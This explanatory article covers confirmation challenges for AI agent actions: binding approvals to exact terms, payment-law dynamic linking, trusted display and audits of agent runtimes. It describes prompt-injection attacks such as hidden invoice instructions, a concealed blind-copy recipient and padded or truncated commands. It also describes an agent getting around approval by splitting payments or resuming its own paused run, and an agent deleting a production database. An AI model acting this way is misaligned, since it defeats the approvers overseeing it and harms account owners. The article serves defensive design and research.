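# Confirmation challenges for AI agent actions: exact terms, single use and step-up authentication

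## What a confirmation challenge is and what it can stop

A confirmation challenge is a request for an authorized person to approve one specific action by an AI agent before the action can run. When the agent proposes an action, such as making a bank payment or deleting a folder, the software around it holds the proposal, shows it to a person (the approver), and goes ahead only if the approver agrees. Developers use these challenges as a form of human oversight. Most people who have used a coding agent have seen one in the form of a prompt to allow or reject a command.

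An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task in many steps, choosing actions and reading their results. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have transferred money out of the user's account by the time the user notices.

### From a proposal to its effect

A language model can only produce output. To act on the world, it emits a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and gives the details the operation needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a specification for connecting models to outside systems. Its *Tools* (2026) sets out one format for these messages and gives the example of a call to a weather tool with "New York" as the location.

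A payment looks much the same. Suppose the owner of a small company tells an agent to pay this week's invoices, and one of them is for £5,000 from a supplier, Example Ltd. The agent has a tool for making payments from the company's bank account. In MCP's format, without some bookkeeping fields, the call would be:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "make_payment",
    "arguments": {
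      "payee": "Example Ltd",
      "account": "12345678",
      "amount": "5000.00",
      "currency": "GBP"
    }
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. "The model never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models. Ordinary software does the running, in this order:

1. The application sends the model the owner's request, with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts.
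2. The model returns a tool call for the payment.
3. The application reads the call and passes the payment request to the bank, along with a credential that lets it act on the account.
4. The bank checks the request and moves the money.
5. The result goes back to the model, which proposes another call or finishes.

A developer can insert a confirmation inside the application, between steps 2 and 3. The bank can insert one between steps 3 and 4. The bank is the protected service here, meaning the system that carries out the action and can refuse it. A check inside the application covers only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run its own commands and finds the bank credential in a file could send requests to the bank directly. A check at the bank covers that route too, although the bank has less information than the application about what the owner originally asked for. MCP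 could support such a check because it lets a server respond to a tool call with a notice that it needs more input, then complete the call only when the application resends it with that input.

A model can also ask in the conversation whether it should go ahead, but nothing prevents it from making the tool call without asking.

Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually receives notice of a call only after the call has finished. The application's developer can decide beforehand whether to enable such a tool, but cannot hold an individual call for approval.

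Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications "should" show users a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent data leaks. In standards language, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The protocol also leaves the interface design open, so a developer can build on MCP and still ship an agent that never asks for confirmation.

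### Three causes of a wrong action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) lists prompt injection, hallucination and misconfiguration as things that can misdirect an agent. Hallucination and misconfiguration are honest errors, while prompt injection is an attack. An agent might also pursue something its user did not ask for, with no mistake or attacker involved. A confirmation helps to a different degree in each case.

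A confirmation challenge can stop an honest error, such as when the model misreads an invoice and proposes £5,000 instead of £500, or picks the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. A person can catch this because they often know things the model was never told. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can have some of this knowledge. For example, whether it is safe to "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" depends on how the user works, and the request does not include that information. But the approver can catch an error only if it shows in the details and they know the right answer, so an owner who has forgotten the invoice will approve £5,000 as readily as £500.

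Confirmation is better suited to configuration errors, because the action itself often looks alarming. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox (the isolated environment an agent works in), whose settings let the agent write to live systems during a development task. If every destructive command had required confirmation, a person would have had to approve the deletion first, whatever the settings allowed.

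In a prompt injection attack, someone plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. The invoice from Example Ltd might contain white text on a white page telling any AI that reads it to send the money to another account. According to Wang and colleagues, automated defenses cannot reliably tell such instructions from legitimate ones when an agent has a wide range of tools, and the same text may also deceive a second model set to check the first. A human approver helps because the attacker controls the model but not the person. This works only if the approver reads something the attacker did not write. If the hijacked agent writes the question, the approver sees the attacker's version of it. Even when the question is accurate, the approver can easily miss one altered account number beside a familiar name and the expected amount.

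The remaining case is an agent that works towards something its user never asked for. Training can leave a model with aims or habits that its developers did not intend. An agent told to finish a market report might buy a data subscription on the company's card to finish it faster. A challenge on payments blocks the purchase and alerts the owner that the agent tried. But it doesn't change the agent's aim, which gives the agent a reason to get around the challenge. The agent could look for an unguarded tool, or split one large payment into several that fall below the threshold for a challenge. To stop such an agent, the challenge has to sit somewhere the agent cannot reach and cover every way of producing the same effect.

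In all three cases a person may still knowingly approve a harmful action, because a confirmation can establish that the person agreed to it but not that it was a good idea. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, accept this limit for their own approval system even when it displays the action truthfully. A dishonest bookkeeper will approve a £5,000 payment to an accomplice, and so will an honest owner whom a fraudster has already persuaded over the phone.

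### Who is asking, and what is allowed

Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorization determines what that party may do. For digital identity systems, the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, tied to an account. It defines "authorize" as to decide to grant access.

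An agent working inside the owner's logged-in bank session passes every authentication check because, as far as the bank can tell, the owner is there. The checks correctly identify the owner but don't establish whether the owner wants this payment. Cross-site request forgery is an older version of this problem in web security. In NIST's example, a customer with the bank's site open in one browser window clicks a malicious link in an email. The click triggers a large transfer that the customer never intended, even though the login was genuine.

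A confirmation challenge supplies the missing authorization for one action. For dangerous actions, a service may combine it with step-up authentication, in which a logged-in user must give stronger or more recent proof of identity.

Four technical terms come up wherever engineers build such checks.

A digest is a short fingerprint of a text, computed by a hash function that turns input of any length into output of a fixed length. According to NIST's definition, changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different digest. A bank can therefore compare digests to check whether a payment is the one the owner approved. For example, the digests of requests for £5,000 and £5,001 will not match.

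A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the text has changed. NIST points out that signatures do not protect against replay, so a copied approval still passes the check when someone presents it a second time.

An application presents an access token to a service in place of the owner's password. IETF's *RFC 6750*, an internet standard, defines the token as "a string representing an access authorization issued to the client". *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft update to the rules for issuing tokens, describes how an application can get limited access on an owner's behalf through an authorization service, which arranges for the owner to approve it. The owner may approve a kind of access, such as making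 payments, without approving any particular payment.

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of keys that belong to one user's account on one website. The site stores the public key, and an authenticator holds the private key. MDN's *Passkeys*, a reference page for web developers, describes the authenticator as a module in the user's device or attached to it. To sign in, the user unlocks the authenticator with a fingerprint, PIN or pattern, which is the same step that unlocks the device, according to FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys*. The authenticator then signs a value that the site has just sent. Engineers also call this value a "challenge", but it is only data to sign and need not describe any action.

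### One action, not a plan or a session

Agents differ in how much they ask a person to approve at once. Claude Code, Cursor and Manus ask about individual commands by default, according to Wang and colleagues' classification of agent products. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause at each tool call and let the approver edit the details before agreeing. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of a plan and later submits the finished code changes for review. Users of GitHub's Copilot CLI can grant permission for a whole session at the start. Only approval of an individual command or tool call is a confirmation challenge in the sense used here, and the £5,000 payment shows the risks that remain under the other arrangements.

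The owner might approve a sensible plan such as "open this week's invoices and pay them". The plan contains no account number, and perhaps no amounts, because the agent has not opened the invoices yet. Any hostile instruction in the invoices will reach the agent only after the owner has approved the plan.

If the owner approves a session, the agent may use the payment tool until the session ends. The permission covers the £5,000 payment to Example Ltd and every other payment the agent proposes in that time, including ones the owner would have refused.

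Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well for code, because a reviewer can discard a proposed change before it reaches the live product. It works badly for payments, because by the time the owner reads the bank statement, they can only try to get the money back.

These broader arrangements interrupt people less often. This is a benefit because repeated requests cause approval fatigue, where people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them.

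### How common runtime approval is

Wang and colleagues (May 2026) surveyed 21 widely used production agent systems for coding, operating a computer and business tasks. Fifteen of them (71%) had runtime approval, the paper's term for any mechanism that pauses the agent while a person decides. Sixteen let people limit the files, networks or tools an agent can access, and 14 let people write rules for the agent. Every system had at least one of these three controls.

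The figure of 15 comes from public documentation as of April 2026, so it shows how many products offer approval but not how often users leave it on. Cursor and Copilot CLI both have modes that skip it. The count also includes Devin's approval of plans and Copilot CLI's session-wide permissions, so fewer products may well challenge each consequential action. Wang and colleagues treat the agreement among so many independent developers as large-scale validation of keeping people involved. It is decent evidence that developers find approval workable and that customers tolerate it, but it doesn't show how many bad actions approval stops.

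Whether the owner's approval protects the company's £5,000 depends on five questions. Did the approver agree to this amount going to this account, or just to "a payment"? Did the approver see the real details or the agent's description of them? Who approved, and could the agent have produced the same answer by itself? If the payment request reaches the bank twice, how many times does the approval count? Was the approver paying attention?

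## Exact terms: tying an approval to one action

If the company's owner approves a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd, that approval should work only for that payment. Engineers call this binding. An approval is bound if the protected service rejects it for any action whose exact terms differ from those the approver agreed to. The exact terms are all the details that determine the action's effect, such as the amount, the currency and the receiving account.

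Kodathala and colleagues define binding by two conditions. The digest of the action that runs must equal the digest in the approval, and the approver's signature must cover that digest. The first condition fails if the action has changed since approval. Without the second, an attacker could change the action and edit the approval record to match.

### How the check works

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), that sits between the agent and the services it uses, on a machine the agent cannot reach. For the £5,000 payment, a gateway of this kind would do the following:

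1. **Write the call in canonical form.** The gateway keeps the details that affect the outcome, drops the agent's explanation of why it wants to pay, and writes the rest in a fixed order and spelling. ASU follows RFC 8785, a standard way of writing JSON, the text format that MCP calls use. The result might be:

```json
{"account":"12345678","amount":"5000.00","currency":"GBP","payee":"Example Ltd","tool":"make_payment"}
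```

2. **Compute the digest.** The gateway does this with a hash function called SHA-256. Call the result D1.
3. **Attach the approval to the digest.** The gateway stores the call and shows it to the owner. If the owner agrees, the owner's phone signs a message containing D1, an identifier for this approval and a nonce (a value used only once).
4. **Recompute just before execution.** When the agent asks the gateway to go ahead, the gateway puts the call it has just received into canonical form and computes the digest again.
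5. **Refuse on any mismatch.** If the new digest is D1, the payment goes to the bank. Otherwise nothing runs.

Now suppose a hijacked agent changes the account number to 87654321 after the owner has approved the payment. The payee is still "Example Ltd" and the amount is still £5,000, but the canonical text has changed, so step 4 produces a different digest, D2. The gateway refuses the payment because the owner signed D1. To pay the new account, the agent has to ask for approval again, which gives the owner another chance to notice the account number. The check relies on nobody being able to find two texts with the same digest, which Kodathala and colleagues assume for SHA-256.

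As a further precaution at step 5, ASU executes the copy of the call it stored at step 3 and uses the agent's second version only for the comparison. The agent therefore cannot alter the call between the check and the payment.

The signed message at step 3 needs a fixed format too. If a program joined the identifier and the nonce directly, identifier "12" with nonce "345" would give the same text as identifier "123" with nonce "45", and a signature on one would be valid for the other. ASU avoids this by signing an object with labeled fields. All this takes little computing time. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the time the person takes to decide.

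A bound approval can add to a system's other rules instead of overriding them. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call, such as sending one particular message to one recipient. The call fails immediately if it doesn't match the permit, and it must also pass the ordinary policy. *Agenra* includes a theorem that every protected call that runs has passed the policy and used up a permit issued earlier in the same task for its exact operation and arguments.

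### Dynamic linking in payment law

European law has a similar requirement for online payments. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 governs strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are with at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. Article 5, titled "Dynamic linking", is in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. It deals with the authentication code, the value that the process produces, and has four requirements:

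- The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- "Any change to the amount or the payee" must invalidate the code.

The third and fourth requirements amount to steps 4 and 5 of the gateway's check. The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its Recital 4 lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

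The European Banking Authority (EBA) has also clarified what makes a code specific to a payee. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they cannot process the letters in an IBAN, the international format for account numbers. The EBA said that the code may include part of the IBAN or none of it, provided the four requirements still hold. This leaves room for a bank to issue a random code that contains none of the payment details, store it with the full details, and refuse it for any other payment.

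The relevant version for the £5,000 payment is the British one, in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The rule may move, because the government plans to take authentication requirements out of the technical standards so that the FCA can put aspects of them in its own rules, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*.

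The EU is also replacing its payment legislation. In a compromise text of April 2026, the Council of the EU kept the requirement to link a remote payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. The European Parliament still had to vote then.

Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, which is too little for most agent actions. An email has no amount, but its recipients, text and attachments all matter. The rule also has a gap when a payer approves several payments at once, because the code need only be specific to the total and the list of payees. If the owner approves £5,000 for Example Ltd and £500 for a second supplier, swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the list unchanged. ASU's canonical form covers every argument of a call, along with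 the user, the session, the agent and an expiry time. It also rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, so an agent cannot add a field that the gateway cannot interpret.

### A price that moves by a penny

If the invoice turns out to be for £5,000.01, the digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses the payment. Similar texts have completely different digests, so a gateway that compares digests cannot let small differences through.

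The law is just as strict when the payer knows the price in advance. The EBA holds that the final amount must be the same as the amount the payer agreed to. It was answering the European Banking Federation, which had argued for more flexibility. The federation gave the example of online grocery shopping, where the shop may weigh the goods at 4 a.m. and only then know the price. The customer is asleep and can't authenticate again, so the order is late or fails. The federation also argued that a second check would add no security, because the customer had already authenticated a legitimate transaction. It read the rule on invalidation as covering only changes made during authentication, not afterwards.

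The EBA did not accept this. For card payments where nobody knows the exact price in advance, it in effect treats the amount the payer agreed to as a maximum. The final amount can be equal or lower, but if it is higher, the payer must authenticate again or the bank must decline the payment.

This seems right to me on security grounds, and it applies to agents too. The federation's argument assumes that the later change is honest, but the check exists to catch dishonest changes. With a maximum, the grocer can charge less than the estimate, and a dishonest seller (or agent) still can't take more than the customer agreed to. The approval remains exact, because "at most £5,000" is a term that the approver sees and the gateway enforces.

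A percentage tolerance is riskier. The Payments Association's *Let’s talk about Strong Customer Authentication* describes a 2021 proposal by the FCA to let a price rise by 20% without further authentication. That would add up to £1,000 to the owner's invoice, though a one-off invoice with a printed total needs no tolerance. For some recurring bank transfers, the Council's April text allows the amounts to vary if the payer and payee have agreed on the circumstances, and the payer must use strong authentication to set up the arrangement. This gives the payee a standing permission with limits.

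### A command that stays the same while its effect changes

Suppose the owner approves the command "run cleanup.sh", which runs a short program that deletes temporary files. Before the command runs, someone edits the program so that it deletes customer records instead. The command's text hasn't changed, so its digest is the same, the check passes, and the agent deletes the records.

The approval was not properly bound because the exact terms left out the file's contents, which affect what the action does. One remedy is to include a digest of the contents in the canonical form. The gateway should then run the same copy of the file it used to compute the digest. If it checks the file and then opens it again by name to run it, an attacker can still swap the file in between.

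A related problem arises with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. After someone approves an action on a link, the link could be changed to point somewhere else. ASU replaces a link with the location of the actual file before computing the digest, at least when the file is on the gateway's own machine. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, swapping the link after approval worked every time against approvals of a whole session and against one-time codes, but never against a design that tied the approval to the call's digest. Tying an approval to a file's location doesn't stop the file's contents from changing, so the cleanup.sh problem still needs the separate remedy.

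Sometimes the circumstances change while the call stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to pay a vendor's invoice when the company blocks the vendor. The account and amount are unchanged, but the person who approved the payment would probably no longer want it. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a specific version of the task's records, so the approval lapses when the vendor's status changes. *Faramesh* (2026) describes another system for authorizing agent actions, which records a digest of the relevant system state and the version of the policy in force. In the paper's worked example, an email awaiting approval becomes forbidden if the state changes or the policy gets stricter.

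An approval should depend only on information relevant to the action. For a payment, that clearly includes the status of the vendor and the invoice. If the approval also depended on every other record in the company's database, an unrelated sale would void it, and the owner would have to approve the same invoice repeatedly.

An approved call can also do more than the approver expected. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule then creates a notification that nobody approved. Comparing digests cannot catch this because the call is exactly the approved one. EffectMatch instead makes the change provisionally, records every change in the part of the system it monitors, and compares them with what the application approved. If they differ, it cancels the whole operation. On 206 public business tasks, it let through every correct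 run and blocked every incorrect one that Zhang and colleagues tried.

That works for databases that can undo a change before making it permanent. A bank transfer to another company usually can't be undone this way. Once an action has left the system, EffectMatch can only record the problem and stop the agent from continuing as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Two ways of writing the same call

An agent can write the same action in many ways. It might put the amount before the account in one call and after it in the next, or write "5000" in place of "5000.00". If the gateway hashed the raw text, each version would have a different digest and count as a new action, so the gateway needs to convert each action to a canonical form first.

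*Faramesh* illustrates this with three calls that send the same email. The second has its fields in a different order, and the third has a stray space after the message and an empty extra field. The software converts all three to the same canonical form, so they have the same digest. It does this by filling in default values, replacing synonyms such as "prod" and "production" with one agreed term, and sorting the fields.

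Every such step assumes that some difference doesn't matter, and the assumption has to be right for the tool in question. A space at the end of an email is harmless, but at the end of a password it changes the password. The order of an email's recipients rarely matters, while the order of two commands can matter a great deal.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, make the same point about standards for writing data in a fixed way. Sorting the fields ensures that the same data always produces the same text, but it can't show that an account number in British format and one in international format belong to the same account. That requires rules written for each tool. In their design, the system rejects a call if those rules leave its meaning ambiguous.

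If the terms of an approval are too narrow, harmless differences force a new request. The owner has to approve the same payment again, and the extra prompts add to approval fatigue. Narrow terms can also cause a double payment. If an agent retries a payment in slightly different words, the system may treat the retry as a separate action with its own approval.

If the terms are too loose, a different action passes as the approved one. This is usually worse than rejecting an approved action over a difference in spelling, because the system runs something nobody agreed to and gives no sign that anything is wrong. A rule that treats more spellings as equivalent makes false rejections rarer but false matches more likely, unless whoever writes it understands the tool well.

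Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes a mild form of the narrow error. Kodathala and colleagues found that its digest covers the whole action and that the toolkit refuses substituted calls. However, the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format, and three of the five decimals they tried would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch would cause a needless refusal but wouldn't let an unapproved action through. Writing amounts as text, as in the payment above, or in whole pence avoids the problem.

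Xu and colleagues tested their tool-specific rules on held-out pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. In 324 pairs the two calls had the same effect, and in another 324 they had different effects. The share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to recognize fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to 3. It never treated two calls with different effects as equivalent.

With a remaining error rate of 0.9%, needless requests from this source should be rare. The improvement is harder to judge because the paper's main text does not identify the method that missed 13.9%. The rules confused none of the 324 pairs, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the pairs were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true confusion rate of up to about 0.9%. Attackers also search deliberately for calls that the rules wrongly merge, and they need only one such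 pair.

ASU has some protection against bad rules because it runs the stored canonical form and never the agent's original text. If a rule wrongly drops a detail, the action runs without it and may fail or do less than the user wanted, but the agent can't use the dropped detail to do something the approver didn't see.

### Approving a tool or a session

An approval that names only the tool, make_payment, or only the current session is not bound to a specific payment, because its terms leave out the amount and the account. If a gateway computed a digest of the words "make_payment" and had the owner sign it, all five steps would be present, but the digest would match every later payment.

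Kodathala and colleagues ran scripted tests in which the agent changed a call's arguments after the user had approved the session. This attack succeeded in every trial. It also succeeded every time against one-time codes, since a code with no link to the action can unlock any action. It failed every time against the designs that tied the approval to the call's digest. They say this is the expected result, and the tests mostly confirm that the software does what its design implies.

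Xu and colleagues offer a more informative comparison, with systems that check each call against rules. They ran 282 workflows with attacks that included changing a call's arguments after authorization. Progent, which enforces rules about what an agent may do with its tools, let 17% of the changed calls through. PACT, which also tracks where each argument came from, let through 3.2%, and AIRGuard, which checks the agent's authority when it acts, let through 2.5%. The systems that tied the authorization to the exact operation let none through.

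The rule-based systems did well given their harder task. They had to determine whether the changed call was bad, and a payment to the wrong account may break no rule. With a bound approval, the system only has to detect that the call differs from the approved one.

### Binding in existing agent software

Developers usually build an approval step on a runtime, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and can pause the agent while a person decides. Kodathala and colleagues (October 2026) audited ten runtimes. They tested nine with a simple stand-in for the language model and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Some runtimes offer more than one way to ask a person for approval and one offers none, so the audit has twelve entries. They could measure binding in eight of them.

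Kodathala and colleagues tested whether anyone could change the arguments of a call between approval and execution. They considered changes by someone who can tell the paused agent to resume and by someone who can edit the stored record of the paused run. They did not count changes by the approver, who is entitled to edit an action before agreeing to it.

| Who could change the approved arguments? | Approval mechanisms |
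|---|---|
| Neither party | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval of code, MCP's Python SDK |
| Only someone who can edit the stored record | Google ADK |
| Someone with access to the resume step, or other code that runs after approval | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls |

OpenAI's software ties each call's identifier to one canonical version of its arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ. AutoGen executes exactly the code that the person approved. MCP passed because the arguments stay on the server, but the person's answer is not tied to any particular action, so a dishonest server could still take a different action from the one the person approved.

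In the four that failed, the action that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. Kodathala and colleagues rate this gap as low severity in CrewAI. Other researchers have reported the same gap in released agent products. The solution is to lock the arguments at approval and refuse to run the action with any others.

This matters more when the agent can run commands on the same machine, because it might then be able to resume its own paused run. An agent that can only propose tool calls has no obvious way to do that. The audit covers each runtime as documented, and developers can add a digest check or allow only a trusted service to resume the agent. But a developer who adds only the standard pause and assumes that the approved action is the one that will run would be wrong for half of the mechanisms in the table.

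### What a proof of binding covers

Kodathala and colleagues also checked a model of ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols across any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that no action can run unless the approver's device has signed that action's digest for that approval. The proof assumes that only the device's owner can register it with the gateway.

Proving that the person had approved the action required two more assumptions. The first is that the page asking for the signature shows the same action that the device is about to sign, which is needed because a passkey device does not display what it signs. The second is that the person decides from that description and ignores whatever the agent says about the action. Without the second assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment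 of 500 to an attacker. The person approves, the device signs the digest of the larger payment, and every check on the digest passes.

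## Trusted display: showing the approver what will happen

Binding an approval to a specific action can't stop an attack like the one Tamarin found, in which the agent misdescribes a payment before the owner approves it. The person approving may still read a false description of the action, or a true one that leaves out an important detail.

### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", a phrase Landrock and Pedersen used in the title of a 1998 article. *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) describes it as a popular way to verify online banking transfers, meant to prevent fraud even when an attacker controls the computer the customer is using. For example, the bank might send the transfer details to the customer's phone with a one-time code, which the customer should enter only if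 the details on the phone are right.

For agents, Kodathala and colleagues split the principle into two requirements:

- Trusted code must produce the text from the exact terms of the action. The agent may add an explanation, but only in an area labeled as the agent's own.
- Two different actions must never look the same on the screen.

A description that meets the first requirement is a trusted display. The second requirement is easier to overlook because an accurate display can still fail it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's specification for purchases by agents, includes a sample approval card that shows the payee's name. The merchant chooses that name, but the signature covers a separate identifier. If two merchants both call themselves Example Ltd, their cards can both be accurate and still look identical.

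The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question through the application, in any wording. Kodathala and colleagues used this to request two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000, to different accounts. The requests that reached the application were identical, character for character, and both payments ran after the answer "accept". Under the protocol's specification, developers are to handle sensitive questions on a separate web page rather than through the application.

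*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a proposed internet standard, would require services that adopt it to use trusted display. A protected service that wants approval for an operation issues a signed description of it. The agent passes this description on but must not replace it with its own wording. Software that shows the operation to the user must take the text from the signed description or the service's own records, and treat anything the agent adds as advisory.

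The draft's sample description is for a payment of £5,000 to Example Ltd. It names the payee but omits the payee's account number, so a screen built from the sample alone could not reveal that the account had been switched. The service has to put every detail that matters into the description before signing it.

### One email, three ways to ask

Kodathala and colleagues use an email to illustrate the problem. A user tells an agent to send a report to their boss. An attacker has hijacked the agent, so it prepares the email with a blind copy to the attacker's address, which the other recipients can't see.

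In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks in its own chat window whether it should send the report to the boss, and the user says yes. Because the agent writes the question, a hijacked agent could misdescribe the action. It may also be able to forge the user's approval, since it can write to the channel that carries the answer.

Developers can prevent the agent from answering the confirmation itself by sending a card to the user's phone. But if the agent supplies the card's text, an attacker who has compromised the agent can still control what the user reads. The card could describe the recipient, file and subject line correctly but omit the blind copy, and the user's tap and the signature would still be genuine.

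In the last arrangement, a gateway that the agent can't reach writes the card from the call itself. A simplified card for this email would be:

```
SEND EMAIL to 2 recipients
  to:       "boss@example.test"
  bcc:      "collector@example.test"
  subject:  "Weekly report"
  body:     (full text of the message)

Agent's explanation (untrusted):
  Sending the weekly report to your boss.
```

The user can now see the second address, and the agent can remove it only by dropping the blind copy.

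The agent still chose much of what appears on this card, including the body of the email. An attacker could exploit this, for example by naming one of the call's fields "Verified by client" so that the user mistakes it for the gateway's own judgment. ASU therefore prints field names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix. It puts text values in quotation marks so that users don't mistake the word "true" for a yes/no setting, and lists every recipient in the card's title.

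### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the trusted card helps, but every approver in their experiments was a program, either a simple model of a person or a language model.

The first experiment used AgentDojo, a collection of everyday agent tasks and attacks to insert into them. The researchers formed 609 pairs of a task and an attack. In each pair, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's. The simulated approver compared what it saw with what the task called for.

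The attack succeeded in 54% of pairs when the agent wrote the card and in 3% with ASU's card. The remaining successes were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without requiring approval, such as fetching a web page.

The simulated approver compared the entire card with the card that the user's task should have produced, and it never got tired or missed a character. Kodathala and colleagues call it an upper bound. The fall from 54% to 3% therefore shows that the trusted card contains the information needed to catch these attacks. How often a person would use that information is a separate matter, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

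| Simulated approver | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole card with the task | AgentDojo, false description | 54% with the agent's card, 3% with the trusted card |
| Believes the agent's explanation whenever it is shown | AgentDojo, false description | 54% with either card, 5% with the explanation removed |
| Reads the main fields and sometimes misses a change | Scripted attack, false description | 100% with the agent's card, 10% with the trusted card |

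In the middle row, the trusted card still carried the agent's explanation, labelled as untrusted, and the card gave no protection when the approver relied on that explanation. Removing the explanation restored almost all of the protection. ASU keeps the explanation collapsed by default as a compromise, because an honest agent's reason for an action is sometimes useful.

Leaving out details also lets more attacks through. With truthful descriptions and the approver who sometimes misses a change, a card showing only the payee and the amount let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. A card designed for payments doesn't show an email's subject, text or extra recipients.

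### Tests with 15 language models

Some products already let a language model approve an agent's actions in place of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues gave the same choice to 15 models from nine companies. Each model read the user's request and one pending action, then approved or refused. The actions included 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked slightly suspicious, such as an unusually large payment that the user had requested. The models saw each action in three ways: as the agent described it, on the trusted card, and on the trusted card without the agent's explanation. They made 6,120 decisions over repeated runs.

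The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Every model improved. Individual rates ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. In the blind-copy example, all 15 models approved the agent's version and refused the gateway's. One approved the agent's version because "the action matches the user's request exactly", and what it had been shown did match the request.

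Detection depended heavily on the type of attack. No model caught a hidden recipient from the agent's description, because the description gave no sign of one. The models caught 96% of web addresses with a look-alike letter even without the card, since the agent's description repeated the odd address. Detection with the card was lowest, at 88%, when the attacker swapped one visible detail for another plausible one, such as an account number with two digits transposed. Some models accepted the new value.

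The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless actions, while they refused none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The messages contained dummy text, such as "<report placeholder>", in place of real content. The card displayed this text and the agent's description didn't. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models' stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been 2%.

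The same flaw could have inflated the share of attacks caught, but not by much. Even if every refusal of an attack that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss, the models would have caught 92%.

The reviewing models did equally well with and without the agent's explanation on the card, unlike the simulated approver that trusts the agent's words. This is encouraging for automated review, but the sample was only 23 hand-made attacks, and nobody had tuned them against these models. An attacker who could test different wordings on the reviewing model would probably do better.

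### Shortened text

A phone screen can't show a command of several thousand characters, so the software has to leave part of it out, and an attacker can write the command so that the harmful part isn't shown.

According to GitLab's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026), the approval screen in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could show a shortened version of a very long command while the software kept the full version to run. An approver could see a harmless beginning, approve it, and trigger whatever the attacker had put at the end. The advisory rates the flaw's severity as "high", and version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

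Attackers can hide part of a command by pushing it off the screen, even if the software doesn't cut any text. Unicode, the standard character set for computers, includes several characters that print as blank space. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' demonstrations, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of an instruction to download a program and run it. A card that printed the command as written would appear to contain only a short opening.

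ASU replaces such a run of blanks with a marker showing how many there are, which brings the instruction back into view. For other long values, it shows the beginning, a button to expand the rest and a warning that there is more. A stricter gateway could accept an approval only after the person has opened the full text, or it could reject oversized commands. Rejecting them would block some legitimate work, but an agent can usually put a long program in a file and ask to run the file, with the file's digest among the exact terms.

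### Commands whose effect is not visible

Complete and accurate text doesn't help an approver who can't interpret it. Many users of coding agents could not say what a long shell command does, even if a trusted display showed them the exact command. ASU adds a warning when a call passes program code directly to an interpreter, but the warning doesn't explain what the code will do.

Cryptocurrency wallet users have had this problem for years. A wallet holds the owner's private keys and asks the owner to sign whenever a website requests a transfer or a permission. These requests often consist of raw data or technical field names. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) built an interface that translates them into sentences such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf", with a green, yellow or red risk label. They compared it with a copy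 of a standard wallet in a study with experienced users.

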